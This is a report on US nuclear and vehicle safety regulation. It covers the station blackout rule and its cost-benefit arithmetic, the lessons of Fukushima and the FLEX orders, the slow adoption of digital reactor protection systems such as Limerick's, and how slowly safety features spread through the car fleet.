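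The team examined two plants in detail. At one of them, station blackout could be an important part of the total risk, according to *Item A-44*, the NRC's short official history of the issue.

Critics attacked the study for its incomplete data, faulty calculations and misleading comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partly rejected it in 1979. That same year, partly because of the study, the agency declared station blackout an "unresolved safety issue". The two decisions were compatible, because an estimate can be too uncertain to show that reactors are safe but still good enough to identify which weaknesses deserve attention. The NRC also had separate evidence from tests, in which emergency diesel generators had repeatedly failed to start.

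### How often a blackout would damage a core

A simplified calculation needs only three numbers. Core damage from a blackout requires the plant to lose its outside power, its emergency generators to fail, and outside power to stay off for longer than the plant can cope. The expected frequency is

*f* = *g* × *q* × *u*

where *g* is the number of times per year that a plant loses outside power, *q* is the chance that its generators fail when needed, and *u* is the chance that outside power does not return in time.

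Baranowsky found that an average site lost outside power about once in ten years, so *g* is 0.1. For a plant with two generators, either of which is enough, *q* is typically about 0.001. Utilities restored power within three hours in 90 percent of cases, so *u* is 0.1 for a plant that can cope for three hours. This gives

*f* = 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one damaged core in 100,000 years of operation, about the same as Baranowsky's more detailed estimate for a typical plant. With 100 such reactors, the country could expect one in 1,000 years.

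Both generators fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Each failed about 2 percent of the time, so independent failures would coincide 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the time, less than half the typical rate for both failing. The difference comes largely from *common-cause failures*, in which one fault, such as a maintenance mistake or a problem with a shared fuel supply, disables several machines. Baranowsky counted 22 of these between 1976 and 1985.

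The length of outages varied even more than their frequency. Of the 64 complete losses of outside power from 1968 through 1985, 46 began with faults at the plants, and half of those lasted less than about 20 minutes. Only six resulted from severe weather, but their median length was 4.5 hours. A plant on a stormy coast therefore needed to be able to cope with a blackout for longer than an inland plant with the same generators.

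### Thirteen years to a rule

In 1980 the NRC issued its plan for studying blackouts. An early screening found no plant dangerous enough to need urgent action. In February 1981 the agency wrote to utilities about emergency procedures and training for blackouts, which gave plants some protection while the research continued.

Much of that research concerned the generators. A survey of 86 of them found 253 failures in 13,665 test starts from 1976 to 1980, or 1.9 percent. Of 100 starts after a real loss of outside power, five failed. Five failures are too few to prove that generators did worse in emergencies, but they were a reason not to rely on test results alone. A survey published in 1986 found that only 11 of 78 plants had a formal programme to keep their generators reliable.

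The NRC proposed a rule in March 1986 and received 53 comment letters. According to one critique, the cost-benefit analysis was full of errors, and the industry argued that the agency had greatly underestimated the cost. In response, the NRC raised most of its cost estimates by 20 to 140 percent.

In June 1986 a committee of utilities offered a voluntary alternative. Every plant would write procedures for a blackout, and the plants at greatest risk would reduce that risk. Plants would also run fewer tests that started cold generators at full speed, and would track how often emergency power was unavailable. The plan did not require any plant to show that it could survive a blackout for a specific length of time.

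*Regulatory/Backfit Analysis for the Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-44, Station Blackout* (Rubin, 1988) gives a rough estimate of what the rule would add if the voluntary plan dealt with the riskiest plants. At the remaining plants, the rule would cost $42 million and spare the public 61,000 person-rem of radiation. That is about $690 per person-rem, still below the $1,000 that the NRC then considered acceptable.

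The NRC published the rule on June 21, 1988, 13 years after the Reactor Safety Study, nine years after formally taking up the issue and just over two years after proposing the rule. Research therefore took far longer than the dispute with industry.

The research let the NRC set different requirements for different plants. Rubin rejected a uniform rule, arguing that four hours would be too short for some plants and eight would waste money at others. But he expected most plants to manage four hours without major equipment changes. The NRC could probably have required four hours several years earlier and then added stricter requirements for the riskiest plants.

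The delay carried a small risk. Rubin expected the rule to prevent 2.6 cases of core damage per 100,000 years of reactor operation. With 100 reactors, that is about a one in 385 chance each year of an accident the rule would have prevented. Over the nine years after the NRC took up the issue, the chance was about 2 percent, or somewhat less because fewer than 100 reactors were running at the time, and no such accident happened.

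### Four hours or eight

The rule required each plant to keep its core cool through a blackout of a certain length, called its *coping time*. The NRC's guidance set this at between 2 and 16 hours, depending on the number of generators, their reliability, and how often and how long the site was likely to lose outside power. The times for a plant with two generators, either of which was enough, were:

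| Success rate of each generator | Site with reliable outside power | Intermediate site | Site prone to storms or grid failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 97.5% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 95% to 97.5% | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |

A utility could therefore shorten its required coping time by making its generators more reliable. To cope for longer, it could install bigger batteries or water tanks, or plan to switch off equipment that operators did not need. Utilities chose four or eight hours for all 108 plants.

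Being able to cope with a blackout for longer helped most at plants with weak backup power. Rubin gives the example of a plant that needs two of its three generators, each of which fails 5 percent of the time. Blackouts would damage its core 9 times in 100,000 years if it could cope for two hours, but 0.6 times if it could cope for eight.

### The sum that justified the rule

Under the backfit rule, the NRC had to weigh the gain in safety against the cost. Rubin estimated that the blackout rule would reduce the *core damage frequency* from blackouts from 4.2 to 1.6 per 100,000 reactor-years. He assumed that 100 reactors would each run for another 25 years, so the rule would prevent

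100 × 25 × 0.000026 = 0.065 accidents

A typical accident would expose people within 50 miles to a combined dose of about 2 million person-rem. Rubin added up separate estimates for each site and put the total dose avoided at about 145,000 person-rem. The industry would pay about $60 million, mostly for engineering assessments, procedures and training. That is $414 per person-rem avoided, less than half the $1,000 limit.

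The calculation did not include the money that utilities would save by avoiding accidents. Rubin put the expected savings on cleanup, repairs and replacement electricity at $38 million in present value. Subtracting this from the cost would have made the rule look even better. But with his low estimate of the radiation avoided, 65,000 person-rem, and his high estimate of the cost, $95 million including the NRC's own expenses, the rule would have cost about $1,460 per person-rem and failed the test.

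### Checking the sum afterwards

The NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Station Blackout Rule*, finished in 2000 and published in 2003, compared these predictions with what happened and found a larger reduction in risk than expected. Core damage frequency from blackouts had fallen by 3.2 per 100,000 reactor-years, compared with the expected 2.6. Seventy-two plants had modified their equipment, compared with the expected 39. Only 3 of 102 plants still had generators that averaged below 95 percent reliability.

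The reduction of 3.2 is an estimate from the utilities' own risk assessments, mostly from the early 1990s, not from a count of accidents. For eight plants, those assessments may have understated the frequency of outside power failures by a factor of 2 to 39.

Some of the best evidence comes from Hurricane Andrew, which struck the Turkey Point plant in Florida in August 1992. The plant had recently added two emergency generators because of the station blackout rule. Seawater and rain did not stop them, but water damage to other equipment disabled five older backup generators. Three and a half days into the emergency, one of the two original safety generators stopped for two and a half hours. Without the new generators, the other original one would have been overloaded by 19 percent and would probably have failed, leaving the plant without alternating current.

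The cost estimate was much less accurate. Utilities and the NRC spent about $237 million, nearly four times the $61.5 million the agency had expected. Ordinary changes cost $63 million, close to the forecast of $60 million. Nearly all the error came from 19 additional power supplies, mostly generators, which cost about $174 million. Rubin had considered requiring some plants to add a generator but rejected the idea as too expensive, and he had not expected so many utilities to add one by choice.

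The NRC still judged the cost reasonable, partly because an extra generator let a plant service its other generators for longer without shutting down the reactor. The NRC valued this at about $50 million across 11 reactors. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for example, spent $9.07 million on its generator and expected to save $5.25 million. Even after subtracting savings like these, the rule cost three times the forecast.

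How the rule compares with the $1,000 limit depends on which corrections are made to the original sum:

| Calculation | Cost | Person-rem avoided | Cost per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of industry's cost | $60 million | 145,000 | $414 |
| Actual cost, expected benefit | $237 million | 145,000 | $1,634 |
| Actual cost, revised benefit | $237 million | 178,000 | $1,331 |
| Also subtracting savings on maintenance | $187 million | 178,000 | $1,051 |
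| Also subtracting Rubin's savings from avoided accidents | $149 million | 178,000 | $837 |

If the NRC had known the true cost in 1988, the rule would have failed the simple version of the test. It would have passed only if the agency had also counted the financial savings. In its review, the NRC did not compare the result with the old limit of $1,000 per person-rem, which it had by then doubled to $2,000. It noted that the outcome was within the range forecast in 1988, but that range was wide, from $200 to more than $1,400 per person-rem.

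Costs varied widely between plants. In 1997 the NRC's staff used another method and found an average cost of $4,750 per person-rem, but a few very expensive projects had raised that average. The cost was under $1,000 at about 70 percent of reactors, so the rule was a good investment for most plants even by the original standard.

The review also identified a risk from long outages. In 1998 a tornado cut off Davis-Besse's outside power for 28 hours, and one of its emergency generators became technically inoperable. The extra generator that the plant had added for blackouts relied on auxiliary equipment that would have lost power in a blackout. If the remaining emergency generators had failed early in the outage, the extra one might not have been available, and the core would probably have been damaged. The NRC also noted that restoring power after a hurricane could take four and a half days.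 Both periods were far longer than any plant's coping time.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's northeast coast cut the power lines to Fukushima Daiichi. The three reactors that were running shut down, and the emergency generators started. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled all but one of the generators, along with much of the equipment that distributed their power. The surviving generator served Units 5 and 6 and helped to save them. Units 1 to 4 had no alternating current, and Units 1 and 2 did not get outside power back until March 20.

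Unit 1 also lost its batteries and nearly all its cooling, and its fuel was melting by that night. Steam-driven pumps kept Unit 3 cool for about a day and a half and Unit 2 for almost three days, but workers could not set up another source of cooling before the pumps stopped. Hydrogen from the damaged fuel blew apart three reactor buildings. Around 150,000 people left their homes.

Japanese safety guidance had stated that designers did not need to consider a long blackout, because workers were expected to repair the power lines or generators quickly. In practice, regulators planned for 30 minutes or less. Japan's parliamentary commission on the accident reported in 2012 that regulators had reconsidered this assumption in the early 1990s, after the US rule, but had kept it and asked the utilities to help write the justification.

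The tsunami had also been partly foreseen. In 2008 engineers at the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The plant's defences were designed for about 6 metres. The company treated the result as hypothetical and commissioned further study.

The US rule would not have been enough at Fukushima. The tsunami struck in mid-afternoon, so a plant with an eight-hour coping time would have reached its limit before midnight that day. The eight hours also depended on working batteries, which Unit 1 did not have. Some US plants might have done better because, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC had required portable pumps and other measures for large fires and explosions. But plants did not have to protect that equipment from floods or earthquakes.

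The disaster also showed that the simple formula, which multiplies *g*, *q* and *u*, is valid only if each chance already reflects the events before it. In an ordinary grid failure, the chance that both generators fail is about 0.001. After a tsunami has flooded the generators, that chance is close to 1, and the chance of restoring power within hours is close to zero. If such a flood strikes a site once in 1,000 years, the expected frequency of core damage from flooding alone is about one in 1,000 years, 100 times the figure for a typical plant.

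Baranowsky had listed floods among the possible causes of multiple generator failures, but he left power losses caused by earthquakes out of his frequency estimates. The Reactor Safety Study, which identified the danger of a blackout, had judged tidal waves at coastal plants in the United States to be "negligible risks" because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect. An event of this kind eventually caused the worst blackout, at Fukushima.

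Fukushima also suggests that the 1988 cost-benefit analysis greatly undervalued preventing an accident. Rubin assumed that an accident would cost $1.2 billion in cleanup and repairs and another $1.2 billion in replacement electricity. At $1,000 per person-rem, the radiation from a typical accident added about $2 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly $190 billion. That figure covers several reactors and may be a poor guide to the cost of an American accident. But even if an accident cost a tenth as much, preventing 0.08 accidents, as the NRC's revised estimate implies, would be worth about $1.5 billion before discounting, more than six times what the rule cost. The error in the cost estimate therefore matters less than it first appears.

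### Portable pumps and generators

In July 2011 an NRC task force recommended that plants be able to cope with a blackout for eight hours with installed equipment and for 72 hours with the help of extra equipment on site, by which time supplies should arrive from elsewhere. Without waiting for a rule, utilities had by early 2012 proposed a strategy called FLEX, based on portable pumps and generators, and had begun buying the equipment.

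On March 12, 2012, a year and a day after the tsunami, the NRC issued three orders. The most important required every plant to be able to keep its fuel cool indefinitely without alternating current. Plants would first use installed equipment, then portable equipment stored on site, and finally supplies from outside. The industry set up two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, that could send additional pumps and generators to any plant within about 24 hours. The other orders required better gauges for the water level in spent-fuel pools and stronger vents at boiling-water reactors like those at Fukushima.

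This approach differs from the 1988 rule, which matched each plant's coping time to the outages it was likely to face. Portable equipment can help whatever the cause of the blackout, and without a correct forecast of how long the power will be off, as long as the equipment survives and workers can connect it. The NRC also did not have to show that the benefits justified the cost, because it imposed the main order as necessary for adequate protection of the public.

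Each plant had to comply by its second refuelling after submitting a plan in February 2013, or by the end of 2016 if that came first. Most met this schedule, but the NRC gave some boiling-water reactors more time because their cooling strategies relied on the new vents, and the last deadline for the vents was June 2019. Most plants therefore had the portable equipment less than six years after Fukushima, which was less than half the time it took to write the 1988 rule.

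### What the commissioners removed in 2019

Orders apply only to the companies that receive them, so the NRC's staff also drafted a permanent rule. In 2015 the commissioners decided that guidelines for managing a melted core would remain a voluntary industry programme. The staff sent them a final draft of the rule in December 2016, and they voted on it in January 2019.

The staff's draft dealt with a problem that Fukushima had made obvious. Many US plants had been designed decades earlier, using old estimates of the worst flood or earthquake their sites could face. In 2012 the NRC had told utilities to recalculate these hazards with modern data and methods, and many had found that the hazards could be worse than the original design assumed. The draft would have required plants to make sure their emergency strategies worked under the new estimates.

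The commissioners removed that requirement by three votes to two. The rule, which took effect in September 2019, requires plants to protect the portable equipment only against the floods and earthquakes assumed in their original designs. The majority also removed a requirement for regular drills.

The majority argued that the staff had not shown that a general requirement met the legal test for imposing new duties on existing plants. Hazards differ from site to site, and the NRC was already reviewing each plant's new hazard estimates and could order changes wherever it found a serious weakness. Utilities had also assessed their strategies against those estimates, and many had made improvements.

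The two dissenting commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that the rule let plants prepare for outdated hazards when better estimates were available. They thought it abandoned one of the main lessons of Fukushima and left important protections to the industry's goodwill.

The decision may have changed little in the short term at plants that had already prepared for the worse floods and earthquakes, but it matters more over the decades that reactors run. A utility that voluntarily moves its pumps to higher ground can later move them back, and an NRC inspector has weaker grounds to object. The majority had a reasonable case for treating sites individually, but this depends on the agency following up each new estimate. At Fukushima, the owner had a calculation of the larger wave three years before it came, and nobody made the company act on it.

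## Digital instrumentation and control in US reactors

The station blackout rule made utilities pay for protection that many had not planned to buy. With digital controls, the roles were at least partly reversed. Utilities said they wanted to replace the ageing analog electronics that shut a reactor down in an emergency, but that NRC safety reviews discouraged them. No rule has ever required the change, so each owner decides whether to apply for NRC approval. In January 2026, the NRC approved its most ambitious project of this kind, at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, and noted that much of the US fleet still relied on analog controls (NRC, 2026).

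### From voltages to software

A reactor's protection system measures quantities such as pressure, water level and the intensity of the chain reaction. It typically has four separate channels, each of which compares its own measurement with a limit. If the measurements in two channels cross the limit, the system inserts the control rods, and for some signals it also starts the emergency cooling. Because the system acts only when two of the four channels agree, one broken channel can neither block a shutdown nor cause a needless one.

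In an analog channel, the measurement is a smoothly varying voltage or current, which circuits and relays compare with a preset limit. Technicians have to test and recalibrate them by hand. A digital channel converts the measurement into numbers, and software makes the comparison. In *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, Hunton, Herrell and colleagues (2022) write that digital equipment continually checks itself for faults, has fewer parts, and gives operators and engineers data they could not get before. Spare parts for the old analog systems are scarce and expensive, and fewer people know how to maintain them.

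Utilities have long used digital controls for equipment that the NRC does not class as safety-related, such as turbines. *NRC Moves to Boost Nuclear Plant Digital Upgrades*, an article by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gives the example of Duke Energy's Catawba and McGuire plants, which began a four-year upgrade in 2006. Operators there had controlled the water level in the steam generators by hand at low power, a difficult task that sometimes ended in an automatic shutdown. The new controls adjust the level automatically.

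### One mistake in every channel

Four channels protect a reactor well if they fail independently. But if all four run the same software, they also share its mistakes. Suppose that each channel has a chance *p* of failing when needed, and that a shared fault disables all four with a chance *c*. The system fails if three or more channels fail, so its chance of failure is roughly

*P* ≈ 4*p*³ + *c*

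If *p* is one in 1,000, independent failures disable the system four times in a billion. If *c* is one in 100,000, the shared fault is 2,500 times as likely to disable it, and adding a fifth channel with the same software would make almost no difference. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows *c* for a real system.

Testing can't easily show whether the software in a reactor's instrumentation and control systems is reliable enough. Eric Benner and Steven Arndt of the NRC explain why in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (2021). The output of analog equipment changes smoothly with its inputs, so engineers can test it at a limited number of points and predict what it will do in between. A small software error can cause unexpected behaviour under one particular combination of inputs but not under similar ones. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of failure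 per trial is below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure.

In 1994 engineers at Turkey Point in Florida discovered a software fault in the devices that connect emergency equipment to the backup generators in the right order. The fault came from automatic self-testing, one of the main attractions of digital equipment. While a device was running certain self-tests, it could fail to respond to a real emergency signal. All four devices had the same software and therefore the same defect.

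Analog plants have common-cause failures too, including failures of emergency diesel generators. Twice within four days in February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor at Salem, New Jersey, failed to open automatically. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. Since 1984, the NRC has required plants to have backup equipment, independent of the main protection system, in case a reactor fails to shut down.

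The main defence against a shared software fault follows the same principle, which engineers call *diversity*. A second system does the most important jobs using different technology. If the main system fails once in 100,000 attempts and the second fails once in 100, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both fail is one in 10 million. Even a mediocre backup of this kind helps far more than extra copies of an excellent system, which would all share the same fault. Sizewell B in Britain, for example, has a computerised protection system and a second one without computers. The other defence is to write software in a disciplined way, with separate teams checking the finished code against each requirement.

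Both defences cost money. A second system needs its own parts, tests and training, which reduces the savings that make digital equipment attractive.

### Thirty years of guidance

In 1993 the NRC's commissioners decided to treat a shared software fault as unlikely but possible, and to require a way to cope with it. The agency then asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review digital instrumentation and control. In 1997 the council's committee agreed that such faults were credible and that diversity was an appropriate answer.

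The NRC published its first review guidance for digital systems the same year. Because testing the finished product was not enough, reviewers would also examine how the developer had specified, written and checked the software. Benner and Arndt point out that the NRC therefore reviews digital systems while engineers are still designing them, which it does not do for most other reactor parts. A utility had to spend heavily on a design before it knew whether the agency would accept it.

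Duke Energy was the first to get a large digital project approved and installed. It applied in 2005 to replace the shutdown and emergency-cooling controls at its three Oconee reactors in South Carolina, withdrew the application, and submitted a new one in January 2008. The NRC approved it in January 2010, two years after the second application and about five years after the first. Duke installed the system between 2011 and 2013.

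Other utilities were slow to follow. In November 2006 they had complained to the NRC's commissioners about the difficulty of getting digital safety systems approved, and from 2007 to 2011 the agency ran a project to clarify its guidance. It tested a new application procedure on the Diablo Canyon plant in California, whose owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, applied in 2011. The NRC approved the system in December 2016. By then the company had announced that it would close the plant, and it never installed the system.

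NRC rules let owners make some smaller modifications without the agency's prior approval, but in November 2013 the NRC told the industry that the guidance for making digital changes this way was inadequate. Many in the industry replied that they were reluctant to install digital systems, with or without prior approval, unless reviews became more efficient and predictable. The commissioners ordered a broader strategy, and the staff produced an action plan in 2016.

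The plan led to three main changes:

- In May 2018 the NRC clarified how owners could install digital equipment in less critical safety systems without prior approval. This took more than three years of work with the industry and over 50 public meetings, by NEI's count.
- In December 2018 it created a shorter review for major projects. The owner submits one application instead of two, and the NRC decides earlier in the design. The risk is that a big design change after approval may need another review.
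- In 2020 it began to match the depth of its reviews of shared software faults to the importance of the equipment.

In May 2023, the commissioners revised the 1993 policy, after the agency had kept its basic position for 30 years. An owner can now use risk analysis to justify how much diversity even the most important systems need, according to Dorman (2023).

Narrower projects could move faster. Some US reactors have used computers in part of their shutdown systems since about 1980. In 2020 the utility Entergy applied under the shorter procedure to replace such computers at its Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the NRC approved the change about a year later.

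### Turkey Point stops, Limerick slips

Two utilities applied for much larger replacements in the summer and autumn of 2022. One of them, Florida Power and Light, wanted to replace three systems at Turkey Point, including the one that shuts the reactors down. The NRC accepted the application for review in October. In June 2023 the company asked the agency to suspend the review because of "unforeseen material supply issues". The review had lasted about eight months by then and had had little time to delay the project. The company intended to reduce the project's scope and tentatively planned to submit a revised application that December.

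Limerick had more help from the US Department of Energy, which chose it as a model for other plants and awarded its owner, Exelon Generation (now Constellation), $50 million towards the cost. Exelon was to add $42 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Limerick to digitalise safety system in US 'first'*. In October 2021 the supplier, Westinghouse, announced a contract to replace the shutdown system and several others with a single digital one (Westinghouse, 2021). The new system also controls emergency cooling and the valves that isolate the reactor. Early design work showed that it would affect electronics in 20 of the plant's systems.

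Constellation applied on September 26, 2022, and planned to install the system in Unit 1 in April 2024. The NRC aimed to finish its review in March 2024. Both the installation and the review were delayed. In May 2023 Constellation reported that its designers needed more time, and two months later the NRC moved its target to October 2024 because the company was late with information. Constellation also had to resubmit the application in September 2023 because it had included trade secrets in the public version.

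The NRC's approval letter, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 supplements to the application. Ten date from 2025, and some answered NRC questions about how the equipment would withstand earthquakes, heat and electrical interference. The NRC signed the approval on January 2, 2026, and announced it on January 5. The review took three years and three months, 22 months longer than planned.

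The design also wasn't ready, so the regulator wasn't solely responsible for those 22 months. During 2025, inspectors watched Westinghouse test successive versions of the software (Bollock, 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report of Westinghouse Electric Company No. 99900404/2025-201*). An approval in October 2024 would have come before the company had finished checking the software it was going to install. The inspectors found no violations in 2025. A year earlier they had found two lapses in quality control, one over evidence that a supplier met its requirements and one over poorly documented corrections, and Westinghouse had since fixed both.

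The installation dates slipped as follows:

| Date of plan | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original application, 2022 | April 2024 | Later |
| May 2023 | Later | April 2025 |
| November 2024 | 2026 | 2027 |
| January 2026 | "Upcoming refueling outages" | "Upcoming refueling outages" |

Unit 1 refuelled in the spring of 2026. Constellation's (2026) account of the work mentions cooling towers and generator parts but no digital protection system, and the company says the unit is ready to run for 24 months. In July it filed a further application, *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), for more flexible deadlines for repairing a faulty channel. The company had given up this flexibility for some equipment while it completed the new design and its risk analysis. The changes would take effect within 180 days after the outage in which each unit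 gets the new system, but the application gives no date for that outage. If both units keep to a two-year cycle, the next opportunities to install the system are 2027 for Unit 2 and 2028 for Unit 1.

The changeover itself carries a risk because workers need to start removing Limerick's old backup shutdown controls while the reactor is still running. The NRC's *Constellation Energy Generation LLC; Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2; Exemption* (2024) allows this for 30 days before each unit's outage if the reactor runs at no more than 90 percent power and operators can start a backup shutdown system by hand within five minutes. The exemption for Unit 1 applies only to the 2026 outage, so Constellation would apparently need a new one for any other outage.

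The NRC calls Limerick the first operating plant that it has authorised to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one. Oconee had digital shutdown and emergency-cooling controls more than a decade earlier, so Limerick's system is new mainly in how many functions it combines.

### Earlier adoption abroad

Several countries put computers in charge of reactor protection long before Oconee did.

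| Plant | Country | Digital protection in commercial service | Type of project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paluel 1 | France | 1985 | New reactor |
| Sizewell B | United Kingdom | 1995 | New reactor |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Japan | 1996 | New reactor |
| Paks 1 to 4 | Hungary | 1999–2002 | Replacement |
| Ulchin 5 | South Korea | 2004 | New reactor |
| Oconee 1 | United States | 2011 | Replacement |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | 2023 | New reactor |

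Most of the early examples were new reactors, whose designers could choose digital equipment without replacing anything that worked. The United States completed very few reactors between the mid-1990s and 2023, which explains much of the 26-year gap between Paluel and Oconee. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because Hungary replaced the protection systems of four working reactors at Paks about a decade before Duke replaced Oconee's. Paks is therefore the fairest comparison for measuring the American delay, although a single foreign plant is limited evidence.

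### Why US owners waited

The industry attributes the delay to regulation. *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023), a report by Idaho National Laboratory and Constellation, says that regulatory barriers had "largely precluded" replacing the main safety systems. Constellation had an obvious interest in saying so, but the NRC repeatedly tried to fix its guidance, which suggests that the complaint was justified. A utility considering a digital system in 2012 could see that Oconee had needed two applications and could not tell how long its own would take.

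Regulation alone cannot explain the delay. Hunton and colleagues also write that the barriers had "now been largely addressed", yet utilities still hesitated because none wanted to be the first to use the new procedure for such an important system. Each had a reason to let another company pay for the mistakes. The federal money for Limerick was meant to solve this problem.

Cost is at least as good an explanation. Schumacher (2024), in *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*, a presentation by an engineer on the project, gives an illustrative business case in which upgrading two reactors costs $70 million to $120 million, saves more than $4 million a year and pays for itself in 12 to 15 years. Savings of $4 million a year would take more than 17 years to repay even the lower cost, so the calculation must also include other benefits, such as avoiding the rising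 price of old parts. By January 2026, Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million. Recovering that at $4 million a year would take about 42 years, but the plant's licences expire in 2044 and 2049, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. The federal grant improves the business case for Limerick, but the next plant may not get one. A utility that expects to close a reactor within ten years has little reason to start an upgrade.

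Short outages lengthen delays, as they did for the Three Mile Island repairs. Limerick's 2026 refuelling took just over 20 days, and the next chance to work on the same unit comes two years later. The problem is greater for a digital protection system because workers must replace many connected systems at once.

Finally, the old equipment still worked. As long as a plant could find spare parts, its owner could put off a large, risky project for another cycle without breaking any rule. The NRC shortened its procedure in 2018, but by the end of 2022 there had been only one modest project and two large ones, which suggests that regulation was not the only obstacle. Both large projects then ran into problems with supplies or design. Uncertain reviews probably explain much of the delay before 2018, while cost and the lack of urgency explain more of it since.

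### Did caution cost safety?

The harm to people from delay is less clear in this case than it was for airbags or stability control. Even Hunton and colleagues, who argue for replacement, write that the existing safety systems "have performed their functions admirably". US reactors have accumulated more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core-damage accident, nearly all of that time with analog protection. The expected benefits at Limerick are mostly lower costs, fewer manual tests and better information, and the published business case includes no figure for accidents avoided.

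The digital record is also good, though shorter. France's 24 reactors of the Paluel type and its successors have run with computer-based protection for more than 800 reactor-years, and none has suffered core damage. This shows that the technology can work well in practice, but not that it is safer than analog equipment. With no accidents in 800 reactor-years, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 270 per reactor-year (3 / 800), far above what either kind of system should allow. Both the analog and digital records are too short to detect a difference in safety between the two, just as airline accidents were too rare to measure the effect of crew training.

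The remaining evidence is indirect, and it favours caution about the main protection systems. The defect at Turkey Point was the kind the NRC feared, and the developer's own checks had missed it. Requiring a diverse backup guards against such faults, at a cost that regulators and utilities in other countries also accepted. The case for caution is weaker for less critical equipment, which owners had no clear route to replacing until 2018. Caution there may have kept worn parts in service longer than necessary and denied operators equipment that reports its own failures. Nobody seems to have measured how much risk this added.

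## Fleet turnover, retrofits and backfit rules

Limerick's analog electronics have stayed in service for decades because no rule required the owner to replace them. Most old cars also stay in use without upgrades when a new safety standard takes effect, because the standard applies only to new cars. This last stage, from all new cars complying to nearly all cars on the road having the safety measure, takes more than 20 years in the United States. Regulators can shorten it by ordering a *retrofit*, in which owners fit a safety measure to equipment already in use. The FAA often orders retrofits, the NRC usually has to pass a cost-benefit test first, and NHTSA has little power to order them.

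### The arithmetic of turnover

The share of all vehicles in use that have a device is its *fleet penetration*. It depends on how many vehicles people buy each year, how many of those have the device, and how long vehicles last. In year *t* it is

*E*(*t*) = Σ [*N*(*t* − *a*) × *s*(*a*) × *p*(*t* − *a*)] / Σ [*N*(*t* − *a*) × *s*(*a*)]

Here *a* is a vehicle's age, *N*(*t* − *a*) is the number sold *a* years ago, *s*(*a*) is the share of those still in use, and *p*(*t* − *a*) is the share that had the device when new. Both sums run over all ages, so the numerator is the number of vehicles in use that have the device and the denominator is the total number in use. A mandate raises *p* to 1 for new vehicles but does not affect those already sold.

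Suppose that the number of cars stays constant, that owners replace 5.5 percent of them each year (roughly the American rate), and that every new car has the device from now on. If owners always scrap the oldest cars first, every car has the device after 1 / 0.055 = 18 years. If they scrap cars at random, some old cars survive by luck while some new ones go. The share with the device after *n* years is then 1 − 0.945ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent when

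*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.945 ≈ 53 years

| Years after all new cars have the device | Oldest scrapped first | Scrapped at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 25% |
| 10 | 55% | 43% |
| 15 | 83% | 57% |
| 20 | 100% | 68% |
| 30 | 100% | 82% |
| 53 | 100% | 95% |

Which cars people scrap has little effect on a forecast of when half of all cars will have the device (9 years in one case and 12 in the other), but a large effect on a forecast for 95 percent.

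The average American car would be about 9 years old if owners always scrapped the oldest cars and about 18 if they scrapped cars at random. The actual average is 12.8 years, which fits a pattern between the two. Owners scrap few cars in the first ten years, mostly after crashes, and many more after that, but some cars last for decades.

Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) reports a forecast that if every new vehicle had come with forward collision warning from 2013, 95 percent of vehicles would have offered it by 2034. Very few cars had the feature at the time, so fleet turnover would have accounted for nearly all of those 21 years.

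### Forecasts for American cars

The Highway Loss Data Institute uses a more detailed version of this arithmetic. It starts from registrations by model year and uses 30 years of records to estimate how many vehicles of each age disappear in a year. It assumes that sales grow by 0.7 percent a year and that scrapping slows slightly with each model year. It then uses a statistical model to project how many vehicles of each model year have a given feature. For optional equipment, it uses the identification numbers of cars made by 13 manufacturers to estimate how many buyers ordered the feature.

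These are its 2024 forecasts. The figures for stability control include cars on which it was only an option.

| Feature | First model year | Share of registered vehicles, 2023 | Year of reaching 95% | Years from first sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 80% | 2034 | 39 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 57% | 2040 | 38 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 28% | 2045 | 39 |
| The same, with pedestrian detection | 2011 | 21% | 2046 | 35 |
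| Automatic braking in reverse | 2013 | 7% | 2050 | 37 |

Stability control and rear cameras are forecast to reach 95 percent of registered vehicles 22 or 23 years after their mandates took full effect. Automatic emergency braking is forecast to reach that level in 2045, 22 years after carmakers met the first target of their voluntary commitment. A fast start shortens the total time by less than the initial gain. Side airbags reached a quarter of registered vehicles six years faster than stability control, as Automotive Fleet reported in 2012, but the forecasts for reaching 95 percent were only three years apart.

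In its May 2025 update, the institute forecast that 55 percent of registered vehicles would have automatic emergency braking in 2029, according to the National Safety Council. Its 2024 forecast was 51 percent for 2028, so the outlook has hardly changed.

Since the 2012 edition, the forecast for stability control has slipped by five years, from 2029 to 2034. Longer vehicle lives probably explain about two of those years. Vehicles' average age has risen by about a tenth, and lengthening the original 18-year wait after the 2011 deadline by a tenth adds 1.8 years. The pandemic explains perhaps another half a year, because new registrations from 2020 to 2023 fell short of the 2019 level by about half a year's worth in total.

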